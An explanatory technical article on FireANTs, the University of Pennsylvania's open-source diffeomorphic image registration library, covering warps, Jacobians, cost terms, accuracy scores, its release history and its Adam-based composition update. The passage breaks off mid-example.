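# FireANTs: the University of Pennsylvania's open-source algorithm for aligning medical images

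## What image registration is and what Penn released

FireANTs is an open-source software library for image registration, which means aligning one image with another so that matching points coincide. Rohit Jena, Pratik Chaudhari and James Gee developed it at the University of Pennsylvania for three-dimensional images in medicine and biology, such as MRI and CT scans and stacks of microscope slices. It succeeds ANTs (Advanced Normalization Tools), a widely used toolkit that came out of Gee's laboratory more than a decade ago. Both programs work out the alignment of each pair of images from scratch. FireANTs does this with an optimiser taken from deep learning, usually on graphics processors. The main paper on the method, *Adaptive Riemannian optimization for multi-scale diffeomorphic matching* (Jena, Chaudhari and Gee, *Nature Communications*, 2026), reports tests on fourteen datasets of brains,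 lungs and abdomens from six species.

Much research depends on registration. Neuroscientists align hundreds of brains to a template, an average image that serves as a common reference, before they compare patients with healthy volunteers. Lung researchers match a scan taken after breathing in with one taken after breathing out to see how the tissue expands. Microscopists use registration to reconstruct a solid volume from thin slices of tissue. In *FireANTs*, the first preprint on the method, Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2024) add satellite imaging, robotics and astronomy to the fields with the same problem.

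### Two scans of one patient

Suppose a patient has two brain MRIs a year apart, and a doctor wants to know whether the brain has shrunk, where, and by how much. Unusually rapid shrinkage could be an early sign of cognitive decline, the example used in Penn Engineering's announcement, *FireANTs Brings AI Speed and Geometric Precision to Medical Imaging* (2026). Subtracting one scan from the other will not answer the question, because the patient lay a little further to the left the second time, with the chin lower. The same voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, may therefore contain part of the hippocampus in the first scan and the fluid next to it in the second.

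The software deforms one of the two scans, called the moving image, to match the other, called the fixed image. Here the first year's scan is the fixed image.

The simplest correction is a rigid alignment, which rotates and shifts the moving image. The program has to find six numbers, three angles and three distances. An affine alignment can also stretch and shear the whole image, which brings the total to twelve. When the images show two different people, the affine stage has a lot to correct because heads differ in size. For a single patient, it should have little to correct beyond drift in the scanner's calibration. But if the patient's brain has shrunk evenly by one per cent, the affine stage will correct for the shrinkage, and anyone who then measures change from the later stage alone will miss it.

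Rigid and affine maps apply a single transformation to the whole image. They can't widen the fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain while leaving the cortex where it is, which is roughly what ageing and disease do. Deformable alignment gives each voxel its own displacement. A scan of 256 by 256 by 128 voxels, typical of the brain images on which Jena and colleagues first tested FireANTs, has 8.4 million voxels. Each displacement has three components, so the program must find about 25 million numbers, compared with twelve in the affine stage.

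Programs therefore work up to deformable registration in stages. FireANTs' documentation page *Command-Line Interface Tools* describes the usual sequence as rigid, then affine, then deformable, with each stage starting from the previous one's result. The software composes the stages' maps, applying one after another, and reads brightness values from the original moving image only at the end. Resampling the image after every stage would blur it a little each time, because a displaced point almost never lands exactly on a voxel and the program has to interpolate.

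### Warps, Jacobians and folds

The map that comes out of the deformable stage is called a warp. In symbols it is

φ(x) = x + u(x),

where x is a position in the fixed image, u(x) is the displacement stored at that voxel, and φ(x) is the matching position in the moving image. Newcomers often trip over the direction. The warp runs from the fixed image to the moving one, even though it is the moving image that changes shape. To build the deformed picture, the program takes each voxel x of the fixed grid in turn, computes φ(x), and copies the brightness of the moving image at that point.

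Most sets of 25 million displacements make no anatomical sense, because they would send neighbouring bits of tissue to opposite ends of the head or two different bits to the same spot. Researchers usually rule these out by requiring the map to be a diffeomorphism, which means it is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Such a map can stretch and squeeze the anatomy as much as needed, but it cannot tear or fold it. This assumption fails if, for example, a surgeon removed a tumour between the two scans, because part of the first image then has no counterpart in the second.

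A one-dimensional example shows how to test for a fold. Two neighbouring points lie at 10 and 11 millimetres along a line. If the warp moves them by +0.5 and −0.3 millimetres, they land at 10.5 and 10.7. The gap between them is severely compressed, from 1 millimetre to 0.2, but they are still in order. If the warp instead moves them by +0.5 and −0.8, they land at 10.5 and 10.2, so they have swapped places. The slope of the map between them is now −0.3, and a negative slope indicates a fold.

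In three dimensions the map has nine slopes at every point, because each of the three output coordinates can change along each of the three input directions. The 3 × 3 matrix of these slopes is the Jacobian of the map, and its determinant gives the local change of volume. A determinant of 1 means that the tissue around that point has kept its volume. If the first year's scan is the fixed image, a determinant of 0.97 in the hippocampus means that each cubic millimetre of it takes up 0.97 cubic millimetres a year later, a loss of three per cent. The doctor can therefore measure the change at every voxel, provided the calculation includes the scaling from the affine stage. A determinant of zero means that the map has flattened a small volume to nothing, and a negative one means that it has turned the volume inside out. Both are folds, which the FireANTs papers call "singularities", and the map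 has no inverse where they occur.

Researchers report the share of folded voxels even for methods that exclude folds in theory. A computer stores the warp on a grid and approximates the smooth flow in a limited number of steps, which can introduce folds. Jena and colleagues found them in the output of two established methods that are diffeomorphic in theory.

### The cost

Among all permitted warps, the software looks for the one with the lowest cost. Jena and colleagues write the problem in its standard form:

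φ* = argmin over φ of C(I, I′∘φ) + R(φ).

Here, I is the fixed image, I′∘φ is the moving image after the warp φ deforms it, C measures how badly the two images disagree, and R measures how irregular the warp is. φ* is the warp that makes the sum smallest.

Without R the problem has no useful answer. Large areas of the brain's white matter have nearly the same brightness, so a warp could shuffle the voxels there in countless ways and leave C unchanged. R favours warps in which neighbouring voxels move together. It has many versions, including an elastic energy, which treats the tissue like rubber, and penalties on the Jacobian determinant that discourage changes of volume. FireANTs does much of this regularization by smoothing. In the experience of Jena and colleagues, two of the settings that matter most are the widths of two Gaussian blurs, one applied to the gradient that drives each update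 and one to the warp itself. The shrinkage measured between a patient's two scans depends in part on these settings, because heavy smoothing spreads a sharp local loss of tissue over its surroundings and light smoothing lets the warp follow noise.

Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2024) list three built-in forms of the mismatch term C on their laboratory's software page, *FireANTs*, and users can also write their own.

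The simplest measure is squared difference, which takes the difference in brightness between the two images at each voxel, squares it, and adds up the results. It suits images in which the same tissue always has the same brightness. CT scans come close to this because their values are on a calibrated scale. MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so if next year's scan is ten per cent brighter overall, a program that minimises squared difference will deform the anatomy to reduce the difference.

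Local cross-correlation compares patterns of brightness in two images. Around each voxel, the program takes a small window from both images, subtracts each window's mean, divides by its spread, and measures how well the remaining variations agree. Suppose three voxels read 10, 20 and 30 in one image and 15, 35 and 55 in the other. The squared differences add up to 875, which indicates a poor match, but the correlation is a perfect 1 because each value in the second image is double the first, minus five. Jena and colleagues needed this tolerance for brightness changes to align a set of mouse-brain microscope images in which the stain had faded between imaging rounds. Cross-correlation works despite such fading as long as the structures remain visible.

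Mutual information assumes even less about how brightness in the two images is related. It measures how much knowing the brightness at a point in one image narrows down the brightness at the matching point in the other. Bone is bright on CT and nearly black on most MRI, and a program using mutual information can exploit that regularity without being given the rule. This makes it the usual choice for aligning images from different kinds of scanner. But because it accepts any consistent relation between two images, wrong alignments also have more chances to score well.

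When experts have outlined the same structures in both images, C can include those outlines too. Usually nobody has outlined them, so the software can use only brightness.

### Solving each pair, or training a network

One of the two ways to get from the cost function to a warp is to use an iterative solver, which treats each pair of images as a new problem. Jena (2026), in his doctoral thesis *Scalable Matching of Deformed Images*, depicts this as a loop in which the solver deforms the moving image with the current map, compares the result with the fixed image, computes a better map, and repeats these steps until the match stops improving.

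ANTs works this way, and its best-known algorithm is SyN (symmetric normalization), which Gee and three co-authors published in 2008. An ordinary solver deforms the moving image to match the fixed one, and the result can change if the user swaps their roles. This is a problem when measuring change over time, because a bias towards one scan can look like growth or shrinkage. SyN avoids it by deforming both images towards a midpoint, then inverting one of the two half-way maps and combining it with the other. FireANTs includes a version of this scheme, described in FireANTs' *Symmetric Deformable Image Matching*, and a one-directional version that the developers call "greedy".

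The alternative is to train a neural network that takes both images and outputs the warp in a single pass. VoxelMorph, published in 2019, is the standard example. Training typically minimizes the same kind of cost as the solvers do, C plus R, but it adjusts the network's weights and sums the cost over many training pairs. Once trained, the network can align a new pair without a search.

However, the result for a new pair depends on the network's training data. For its comparisons, Penn used VoxelMorph weights trained on a single collection of brain scans, and Jena and colleagues report that accuracy dropped on brains from other collections. Later designs try to reduce this dependence. SynthMorph (2021) trains on synthetic images to avoid relying on the look of one scanner's images. uniGradICON's developers present their 2024 network as a foundation model for registration, meaning one network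 meant to handle many organs and image types without retraining.

In the first preprint, the Penn group concedes that solvers also have a weakness. Medical images are noisy and have few distinctive features, so a solver that relies on brightness alone can settle on a wrong alignment that no small adjustment improves. A network can learn which features to use. The two families can also be combined, with a program taking a network's warp as its starting point and refining it by iteration. Jena tests this combination as well.

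### Scoring an alignment

A low loss value shows that the images match in brightness, but their anatomy may still be misaligned. To check the anatomy, researchers use images on which experts have marked structures or points that the software did not use for the alignment.

Dice overlap measures how closely the outlines of a structure in two images match after registration. It equals twice the number of voxels the outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes, and runs from 0 to 1. If an expert's outline of the hippocampus covers 4,000 voxels in the fixed image, the outline from the moving image covers 3,600 after warping, and the two share 3,200, the Dice overlap is 2 × 3,200 / (4,000 + 3,600), or 0.84. A related score, target overlap, divides the shared voxels by the size of the fixed outline alone, which gives 0.80.

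The Dice score penalizes the same alignment error more in small structures. A cube ten voxels wide that is shifted one voxel along one edge scores 0.90, while a cube four voxels wide with the same shift scores 0.75. The average over many brain regions therefore depends on how it is calculated. Pooling all the voxels lets the large regions dominate, so Jena and colleagues also report a plain average over regions.

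Target registration error, which lung studies rely on heavily, measures alignment at individual points. An expert marks the same landmark in both images, such as a fork in a blood vessel, and the error is the distance between the two marks after alignment. If the warp moves the landmark to (33, 46, 18) in millimetres and the expert's mark in the other image is at (32, 44, 20), the coordinates differ by 1, 2 and 2, and the error is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 millimetres.

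Both scores can miss errors. A warp can match an outline perfectly while scrambling everything inside it, and landmarks don't measure how well the tissue between them is aligned. It therefore helps to read either score together with the share of folded voxels.

### What Penn released, and when

FireANTs began when Jena, then a doctoral student supervised by Gee and Chaudhari, set out to make ANTs run on graphics processors, which its users had often requested in online forums. According to Penn Engineering, he studied the code and concluded that faster hardware would not be enough and that the optimisation method had to change. In the FireANTs documentation, the developers also complain that existing tools were hard to extend and that most still relied on plain gradient descent.

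Jena, Chaudhari and Gee posted the first preprint on 1 April 2024. They state in it that all code and example scripts are available on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and give the address. This is the earliest firm evidence of a public release. If the preprint is right, the code was public by April 2024, and it may have gone up somewhat earlier. A page on the laboratory's website followed in October 2024.

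The preprint then went through several revisions, including one in January 2025 and a fifth version on 4 March 2026. "Registration" in the title became "Matching", so it now reads *Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching* (2024). The 2024 text covers six datasets, while the journal version covers fourteen, and the authors also reworked the mathematical argument for the update rule. Anyone quoting a FireANTs result should check which version it comes from.

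*Nature Communications* published the paper on 9 June 2026, and Penn Engineering announced it the same day. The university's department of electrical and systems engineering ran the story again on 10 July as Scheffler (2026), *FireANTs Brings AI Speed and Geometric Precision to Medical Imaging*. Penn Today, the university's news service, ran a shortened version. Some accounts date the release to July because of the department's posting, but the code had been public for more than two years by then.

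| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | First preprint, with the address of the public code |
| 23 October 2024 | Software page on the laboratory's website |
| 17 January 2025 | Second version of the preprint |
| 4 March 2026 | Fifth version of the preprint |
| 9 June 2026 | Paper in *Nature Communications*; Penn Engineering's announcement |
| 10 July 2026 | Departmental repost of the announcement |

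FireANTs is a library for the programming language Python. Its repository holds the registration code, tutorials, the scripts for the paper's experiments, a program for building templates, and command-line tools modelled on those of ANTs. FireANTs can save its maps in the ANTs file format, so a laboratory can swap it into an existing pipeline without changing the later steps. An optional set of routines for Nvidia graphics processors has to be installed separately.

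### In what sense it is AI

FireANTs uses deep-learning tools but is not a trained model, although the promise of "AI speed" in Penn's headline could easily suggest that it is. The code runs on PyTorch, a library that researchers mostly use to build neural networks. PyTorch automatically calculates how a small change in any of the warp's displacements would change the cost. Adam, an optimiser that is standard for training networks, then updates the displacements, scaling each step by running averages of past gradients. The graphics processor helps because the same small calculation has to happen at millions of voxels at once.

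In a trained network, the optimiser runs over a large collection of images and the outcome is a set of weights that the developers keep and apply to new cases. In FireANTs it runs on the two images at hand, and the outcome is their warp. Nothing carries over to the next patient. Chaudhari told Penn Engineering that the software works "without relying too much on guessing based on past examples", which if anything understates the point, since the algorithm has no past examples to rely on. (In a separate project, Jena built FireANTs into a neural network as one of its layers, and that system does learn.)

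Earlier images can still influence the result through the settings a person chooses. In one experiment, Jena and colleagues tried 640 combinations of step size and smoothing on 40 labelled brains and scored each combination by target overlap. A laboratory that uses the best combination for its own scans is drawing on those 40 brains, but only through three numbers, whereas a neural network stores what it learns from training images in a whole file of weights.

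## Why aligning two scans takes so many steps

The running time of an iterative solver depends on how long each iteration takes and how many iterations it needs. A graphics processor shortens each iteration. Jena and colleagues argue that ANTs also takes too many iterations because it relies on plain gradient descent, which is poorly suited to the shape of the function that registration minimizes.

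Gradient descent changes the warp in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, by an amount proportional to the slope. This works well when the cost is shaped like a round bowl. In a long, narrow valley, the steps must be short to avoid overshooting between the steep walls, so they make hardly any progress along the gently sloping floor. The condition number κ (kappa), which is the largest curvature of the cost divided by the smallest, measures how narrow the valley is. A round bowl has κ = 1. Mathematicians call a problem with a large κ ill-conditioned.

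### Steep across an edge, flat along it

The curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives. It has a row and a column for every number the solver adjusts, which for a brain MRI means tens of millions of each. Jena and colleagues put the memory needed to hold it at more than 15 petabytes. They avoid the full matrix by choosing squared difference as the mismatch:

C = Σᵢ (I(xᵢ) − I′(φ(xᵢ)))².

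Each term in this sum depends only on where the warp φ sends one voxel. Changing φ at voxel 7 doesn't affect the term for voxel 8, so every second derivative that mixes the two is zero. That leaves one 3 × 3 block of second derivatives per voxel, and a computer can calculate κ for each block separately.

Apart from a factor of 2, the block is

∇I′ ∇I′ᵀ + (I′ − I) ∇²I′,

where ∇I′ is the gradient of the moving image's brightness at the matched point and ∇²I′ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term has curvature in only one direction, the one in which brightness changes fastest. Suppose the point lies on the wall of one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. A small shift across the wall exchanges fluid for tissue, and the cost changes sharply. A shift along the wall, in either of the two remaining directions, exchanges tissue for more of the same tissue. Any curvature in those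 directions has to come from the second term, which contains the remaining brightness difference as a factor and so fades as the match improves. At an edge, the valley gets narrower as the solver gets closer to the answer.

Jena and colleagues measured how common this is by computing the condition number, κ, at each voxel in a registration of T1-weighted brain MRI, the usual kind of anatomical scan. More than 60 per cent of the foreground voxels had a κ above 10 at full resolution, and the same was true after they shrank the images by factors of two and four. They give different figures for the extremes. In their paper, they say κ can exceed 10⁵ in typical registration tasks, while in his thesis Jena puts it above 10⁸ for a typical MRI task.

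The Penn group's contribution was to measure the ill-conditioning, which it writes earlier researchers had only speculated about. That is a little unfair to Mang and Biros, whom the group cites for this speculation. *A Semi-Lagrangian two-level preconditioned Newton-Krylov solver for constrained diffeomorphic image registration* (2016) already contains a preconditioner, which makes an ill-conditioned system easier to solve.

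The measurement covers only the mismatch term. Regularization and smoothing couple neighbouring voxels and add some curvature to the objective along edges, so the problem the software solves may be better conditioned than the individual blocks. But plain gradient descent uses one step size for the whole image, which contains both sharp edges and large areas of almost uniform white matter. The condition number of the full mismatch matrix compares the strongest curvature anywhere in the image with the weakest, so it is at least as large as that of the worst block. The calculation doesn't apply to local cross-correlation, because its windows overlap and the matrix no longer splits into blocks.

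### A valley with two coordinates

Jena and colleagues illustrate the effect of κ with a problem small enough to solve by hand. The cost is

f(x, y) = x² + κy²,

and the search starts at (5, 5). The slopes are 2x and 2κy, so each round of gradient descent with step size η replaces x by (1 − 2η)x and y by (1 − 2ηκ)y. The step size has to stay below 1/κ, or y will fail to shrink. With η = 1/(2κ), y reaches zero in the first step, but x shrinks only by the factor 1 − 1/κ each time.

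| κ | Steps needed to cut x tenfold | x after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 229 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 2,301 | 1.84 |
| 100,000 | about 230,000 | 4.95 |

The number of steps grows in proportion to κ, even with the best fixed step size, 1/(κ + 1), which only about halves the count. In the Penn group's own runs of 1,000 steps, gradient descent got stuck when κ was 100 or more. The table shows a better result for κ = 100, so the group presumably used a shorter step.

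Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2014, gives every coordinate its own step size. For each number θ that it adjusts, it keeps two running averages, one of the slope g and one of the slope squared:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

sₜ = β₂sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√ŝₜ + ε)

The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝₜ = sₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

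The division in the last line helps in a narrow valley. At (5, 5) with κ = 1,000, the slopes are 10 and 10,000. In the first step, m̂ is the slope itself and √ŝ is its absolute value, so their ratio is 1 for both coordinates, and x and y both move by η. They also move by equal amounts in later steps, because a slope κ times larger makes both the top and the bottom of the fraction κ times larger, and κ cancels. The two coordinates therefore approach zero at the same rate, and Jena and colleagues found that Adam reached the minimum for every κ they tried, up to 1,000.

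This valley runs along one of the axes. The group also rotated it by 60 degrees. Gradient descent takes the same path as before, rotated with the valley. Adam loses part of its advantage because it has one scale for x and one for y, and the steep direction now contributes to both slopes. Even dividing each coordinate by its own exact curvature would only lower κ from 1,000 to about 750 in the rotated problem. Adam's path changed markedly, but it still ended within 0.001 of the minimum at κ = 1,000.

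Anatomical edges run in every direction, so the rotated valley is the closer model of a registration. Adam can still even out the differences between voxels. It keeps separate averages for each voxel, so it can move a voxel in a dull region as far in one step as a voxel on a sharp edge. But the slope in a dull region is often mostly noise, which Adam also enlarges, so the solver still needs smoothing to keep the noise out of the warp.

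### Why Adam can't simply update a warp

Adam updates its numbers by addition, and adding displacements can fold a warp. Suppose two one-dimensional maps both compress the tissue around some point, each with a slope of 0.4 there and no fold. A map that moves nothing has slope 1, so each displacement has a slope of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Adding both displacements gives a map with slope 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and a negative slope means a fold. Composing the maps instead multiplies their slopes, giving 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is strong compression without a fold.

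Diffeomorphisms therefore form a curved space, in which adding two members can produce something outside the space. The curvature also affects Adam's running averages, which combine slopes from many rounds, each with a different warp. On a globe, arrows drawn in Quito and Oslo lie in different planes, and averaging them makes no sense without a rule for carrying one to the other. Before FireANTs, researchers had two established ways of dealing with the curvature.

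### Following a constant flow

One way is to optimise a stationary velocity field v instead of the warp. This field assigns each point in space a velocity that stays constant in time. The program moves each point along the flow for one unit of time, and the final positions define the warp. The sum of two velocity fields is another velocity field, so the space of these fields is flat and Adam works on it without modification. Reversing the sign of v gives the inverse warp. DARTEL, which John Ashburner of University College London published in 2007, uses this representation. Many neural networks use it too, because they can easily output a velocity field but have no simple way to guarantee that a warp they output directly is valid.

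To turn the field into a warp, programs use a method called scaling and squaring. They divide v by 2ᴹ, which gives a small first step

φ₁ = id + v/2ᴹ,

where id is the identity map, the one that leaves every point in place. They then compose this map with itself, compose the result with itself, and so on M times. Seven compositions cover the same flow as 128 small steps in a row.

According to Jena and colleagues, typical programs need six to eight compositions per round of optimisation, and another six to eight to carry the gradient back from the warp to the velocity field. Updating the warp directly takes one composition per round. They also note that the same change to the velocity field affects the warp more where the field is already large, which can make big deformations unstable.

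The first small step only approximates the flow, so it can introduce folds. The Penn group proves that the step id + εv is a diffeomorphism whenever |ε| is below 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of v, meaning its steepest slope. In scaling and squaring, ε is 1/2ᴹ, so the first step has no folds if L is below 2ᴹ. The Jacobian of the step is the identity matrix plus ε times the Jacobian of v. The condition keeps the size of the second term below 1, which makes the Jacobian invertible at every point, and a theorem of Hadamard's extends this to the map as a whole. Composing a fold-free step with itself introduces no folds.

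The field v(x) = −3x squeezes a line towards a point. After one unit of time, the exact flow shrinks each millimetre to 0.050 millimetres. Seven squarings give 0.048 millimetres. Two give 0.004, which is far too small, but the line doesn't fold. With one squaring, the first step has a slope of 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so the line folds. Under the theorem, 2ᴹ must exceed the steepest slope, which is 3 here, and this rules out a single squaring (M = 1).

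Jena and colleagues tested the rule on one-dimensional fields. A smooth bump with a steepest slope of about 1.9 needed one squaring to be free of folds. Adding a fine ripple to the bump raised the steepest slope to about 63, and the field then needed six squarings, since 2⁶ is 64. A third field, with even finer variation, needed ten. The fields were nearly the same height, so the difference came from how abruptly the velocity changes from place to place. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and a field that is steep because it stretches the tissue may be safe with fewer squarings. Most programs fix the number of squarings, M, before the field's steepness is known, so they either risk folds or waste time on unnecessary squarings. DARTEL's results in a public lung challenge contained folds.

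Stationary flows, whose velocity fields don't change over time, also can't produce every diffeomorphism (a smooth warp with a smooth inverse). The group cites a 1984 result by John Milnor that this is true even of some diffeomorphisms arbitrarily close to the identity, the warp that leaves every point in place.

### Moving on the curved space itself

The alternative is Riemannian gradient descent, which works directly on the warps and accounts for the curvature of the space they form. In each round, the program converts the ordinary gradient into a direction in that space, using a metric that defines lengths and angles there. It then follows the surface in that direction, which on a sphere would mean moving along a great circle.

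Unlike plain descent, Adam also has to carry its running averages over to each new warp, because the directions stored in them belong to the previous one. Carrying a direction from one point of a curved space to another is called parallel transport. On a sphere it takes one line of algebra, and researchers have built versions of Adam for several low-dimensional spaces. For diffeomorphisms, it means solving a system of partial differential equations in every round. Jena and colleagues reject the approach on the grounds that this would take too much computation, but they did not time an implementation. FireANTs avoids the transport by expressing every update as a small step away from the identity map, so that all the stored directions belong to the same flat space.

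### A comparison on forty brains

Comparing DARTEL with ANTs can't show whether velocity fields are the weaker choice, because the two programs differ in many other ways. So the Penn group ran both representations in their own software, with Adam as the optimiser and the same objective function. They used LPBA40, the set of 40 labelled brains on which they had tried 640 combinations of step size and smoothing. Each brain was the fixed image for the other 39, giving 1,560 pairs per combination.

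Direct optimisation had a higher average target overlap across the combinations, and far more of them scored close to the best. The best combination reached 0.7565, and 58.4 per cent of all combinations reached at least 0.74. A user without labelled images for tuning would therefore be more likely to pick a good setting with direct optimisation.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how well a carefully tuned velocity field can do. The group reused the grid from its study of direct optimisation, and it describes the velocity field's shortfall as small. Ashburner and Friston (2011), in *Diffeomorphic registration using geodesic shooting and Gauss–Newton optimisation*, report a mean target overlap of 0.751 on the same LPBA40 brains for DARTEL, which uses a stationary velocity field. Their figure isn't strictly comparable with the Penn group's, since they aligned maps of grey and white matter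 to a group average, while the Penn group aligned pairs of scans. Still, a stationary velocity field can evidently do well on healthy brains that an affine stage has already brought close together.

DARTEL does worse when the displacements are large, as Ashburner and Friston themselves show. They shifted the 40 brains by 12 millimetres, registered them again, and measured how closely the new velocity fields correlated with the old ones. On this measure, where 1 is perfect consistency, DARTEL scored 0.19 when the search started from zero and 0.47 when it started close to the right answer. In a two-dimensional test with simulated shapes, a stationary field achieved a reasonably good overlap but had to introduce extra distortion, which matters to anyone who wants to measure local shrinkage from the Jacobian.

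### Shooting and second-order solvers

Ashburner and Friston were arguing for geodesic shooting, in which the velocity changes as the deformation proceeds. Momentum is conserved, so the initial velocity determines the rest of the motion, much as it does for a thrown ball, and the solver only has to find that velocity. On the shifted brains, shooting scored 0.52 from a zero start and 0.98 from a good one. The Penn papers also use the term "shooting methods" for stationary fields, but the criticism that a constant flow can't produce some warps doesn't apply to a flow that varies. The criticism about the amount of computation still applies, because geodesic shooting also has to follow the flow from start to finish in every round.

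With shooting, the energy of the flow is a consistent measure of how far apart two anatomies are, and it is the same in both directions. The initial velocity or momentum describes the difference in a compact form that researchers can use in statistics. A direct solver's warp does not provide either by itself, so shooting may be worth the slower registration in a study of how brain shape varies across a population.

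Ashburner and Friston also had a different remedy for ill-conditioning. Their Gauss–Newton solver uses approximate second derivatives, which at each voxel are the same products of brightness gradients that appear in the Penn group's 3 × 3 blocks. The solver keeps the whole block, including the off-diagonal entries, which have no counterpart in Adam. It also adds the curvature of the regularizer, which supplies curvature in the flat directions along the edges. On the two-coordinate valley, a single second-order step reaches the minimum, whatever the value of κ or the valley's orientation.

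Real images don't have such a simple cost function, but the solver still converged reasonably well in about ten rounds, where the authors say gradient descent often needs hundreds. Each round took 43 seconds on a desktop workstation of the time, compared with 20 for DARTEL, which also uses Gauss–Newton. The Penn group optimised the velocity fields in its LPBA40 experiment with Adam rather than Gauss–Newton, which is another reason not to judge DARTEL by that experiment.

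CLAIRE, a solver developed by Mang, Biros and others, takes the second-order approach further. It optimises a stationary velocity field and does not store the Hessian, because it needs only the product of the matrix with one vector at a time. *CLAIRE* (2018), the paper that accompanied the software's release, reports convergence after only a few iterations and finds that stationary fields work well for registering two images. But each iteration again takes a lot of computation. On clinical images, CLAIRE spends more than 90 per cent of its running time approximating the inverse of the Hessian, according to *Fast GPU 3D Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (2020).

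Graphics processors have since made second-order solvers practical. In *CLAIRE* (2024), Mang reports solving problems with 50 million unknowns in less than five seconds on a single graphics processor, without any trained network. Ill-conditioning is therefore a good reason to abandon plain gradient descent, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing Adam over a second-order solver. Jena and colleagues cite CLAIRE but don't compare it with FireANTs, so their paper doesn't show how FireANTs would perform against a modern second-order solver.

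## How FireANTs updates the map

FireANTs stores a warp as one displacement per voxel, as other programs do, but it doesn't update the warp by adding new displacements to old ones. In each round it works out a very small warp and composes it with the current one. Jena and colleagues restrict the search to warps that a program can build in this way:

φₙ = (id + ε₁u₁) ∘ (id + ε₂u₂) ∘ … ∘ (id + εₙuₙ).

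Here id is the identity map, each uₖ is a smooth field of arrows that fades to zero at the edge of the image, and each εₖ is small enough that its step doesn't fold the image. Because every step can have a different field, the flow can change over time and produce warps that a constant flow cannot.

Composing steps prevents folds because their slopes multiply, and a product of positive slopes is positive. The difference from adding displacements grows with the number of steps. Suppose twenty steps each squeeze the same bit of tissue by a quarter. Composing them gives a slope of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, which is extreme compression but not a fold. Adding their displacements gives a slope of 1 − 20 × 0.25 = −4, which is a fold. In three dimensions, the Jacobian determinants multiply in the same way, so the result is positive if each step's determinant is positive.

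### Finding a direction that lowers the cost

The update for one round is

φ_new(x) = φ(x + εv(x)).

For each voxel x of the fixed image, FireANTs moves a short distance along the arrow v(x), looks up where the old warp sends that nearby point, and stores the result at x. It has to choose arrows that reduce the objective U.

PyTorch can calculate how the cost responds when the matched point φ(x) itself moves. This gradient, ∂U/∂φ, is an arrow at every voxel, and the formulas below call it g(x). But FireANTs moves x and lets the old warp carry the change over to the moving image. For a small step,

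φ(x + εv(x)) ≈ φ(x) + εJ(x)v(x),

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the current warp at x. The cost therefore changes at the rate

∫ g(x)ᵀ J(x) v(x) dx.

Jena and colleagues call this rate the Eulerian differential of U along v. It measures how fast the cost changes when a short flow along v precedes the warp. If the program chooses

v(x) = −J(x)ᵀ g(x),

the rate becomes −∫ ‖J(x)ᵀg(x)‖² dx. A squared length can't be negative, and J is invertible when the warp has no folds, so the rate is below zero unless the gradient has vanished everywhere. A sufficiently short step along v thus lowers the cost.

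In one dimension, suppose the current warp sends voxel 10 to position 12 and has a slope of 0.5 there. Suppose also that the gradient g is 4, so the cost rises if the matched point moves right. The formula gives v = −0.5 × 4 = −2. With ε = 0.05, the program looks up the old warp at 9.9 instead of 10 and gets 11.95, so the matched point moves left by 0.05. The cost falls by about 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

FireANTs deliberately applies the small flow before the warp φ, so the arrows already sit on the voxels of the fixed image and the program doesn't need the inverse of φ. In the textbook definition that Jena and colleagues adapted, the small flow comes after the warp. Each arrow would then belong at φ(x), between the voxels of the moving image, and the program would need the inverse to bring the arrows back to a regular grid.

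### Why Adam can keep its averages

Each v is a field of arrows on the same grid and describes a short step away from the identity map, whatever the current warp. The possible fields form a flat space, the tangent space at the identity, where adding two fields gives another field. The fields from round 3 and round 300 both belong to this space, so Adam can average their arrows at each voxel with ordinary arithmetic, without parallel transport.

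FireANTs starts every step from the identity map. The cost function changes after each update because the same small step is then composed with a different warp.

The method relies on diffeomorphisms forming a group, so composing any two of them gives another diffeomorphism. Many curved spaces lack such an operation. For example, there is no natural way to compose two points on a globe to get a third.

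However, an arrow stored in an earlier round can have a different effect later. If the slope of the warp at a voxel has fallen from 1 to 0.5, an arrow of length 0.1 that used to move the matched point by 0.1 now moves it by 0.05. FireANTs leaves the stored arrow unchanged. In effect, it replaces parallel transport with another rule for carrying directions from one warp to the next, so its updates generally won't match those of a Riemannian version of Adam. The difference is probably small for the average of past gradients. With Adam's usual settings, a gradient's weight in that average drops to about a third after ten rounds, during which the warp changes little. In the average of squared gradients, the same drop takes about a thousand rounds, which is longer than many registrations.

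The argument that the loss decreases also applies only to v itself. Adam mixes v with older directions and rescales each component, so the resulting step can raise the loss. The same can happen when Adam trains neural networks, where it usually works well anyway.

### Leaving out the Jacobian

To use the formula for v, the program has to compute nine slopes at every voxel in every round and multiply the gradient by them. By default, FireANTs skips this and uses

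v′(x) = −g(x).

The cost then changes at the rate −∫ g(x)ᵀJ(x)g(x) dx, which is certain to be negative only if gᵀJg is positive throughout the image. Jena and colleagues justify the shortcut by splitting the Jacobian into a stretch P followed by a rotation R, so that J = RP. They assume that registration mostly shifts, scales and shears tissue without rotating it much. If R is a small rotation, J is close to P, and gᵀPg is always positive because P is a pure stretch.

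The assumption is stricter than rotation alone requires. If the warp turns the tissue by 60° in the plane of the gradient without stretching it, gᵀJg equals cos 60° times the squared length of g, which is half its value without the rotation. The step makes less progress but still goes downhill, as it does for any rotation under 90°.

Stretching makes rotation more of a problem. Let the warp stretch the tissue tenfold along one axis of a plane and then turn it by 60°. The Jacobian in that plane is

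J = [ 5.00 −0.87 ; 8.66 0.50 ],

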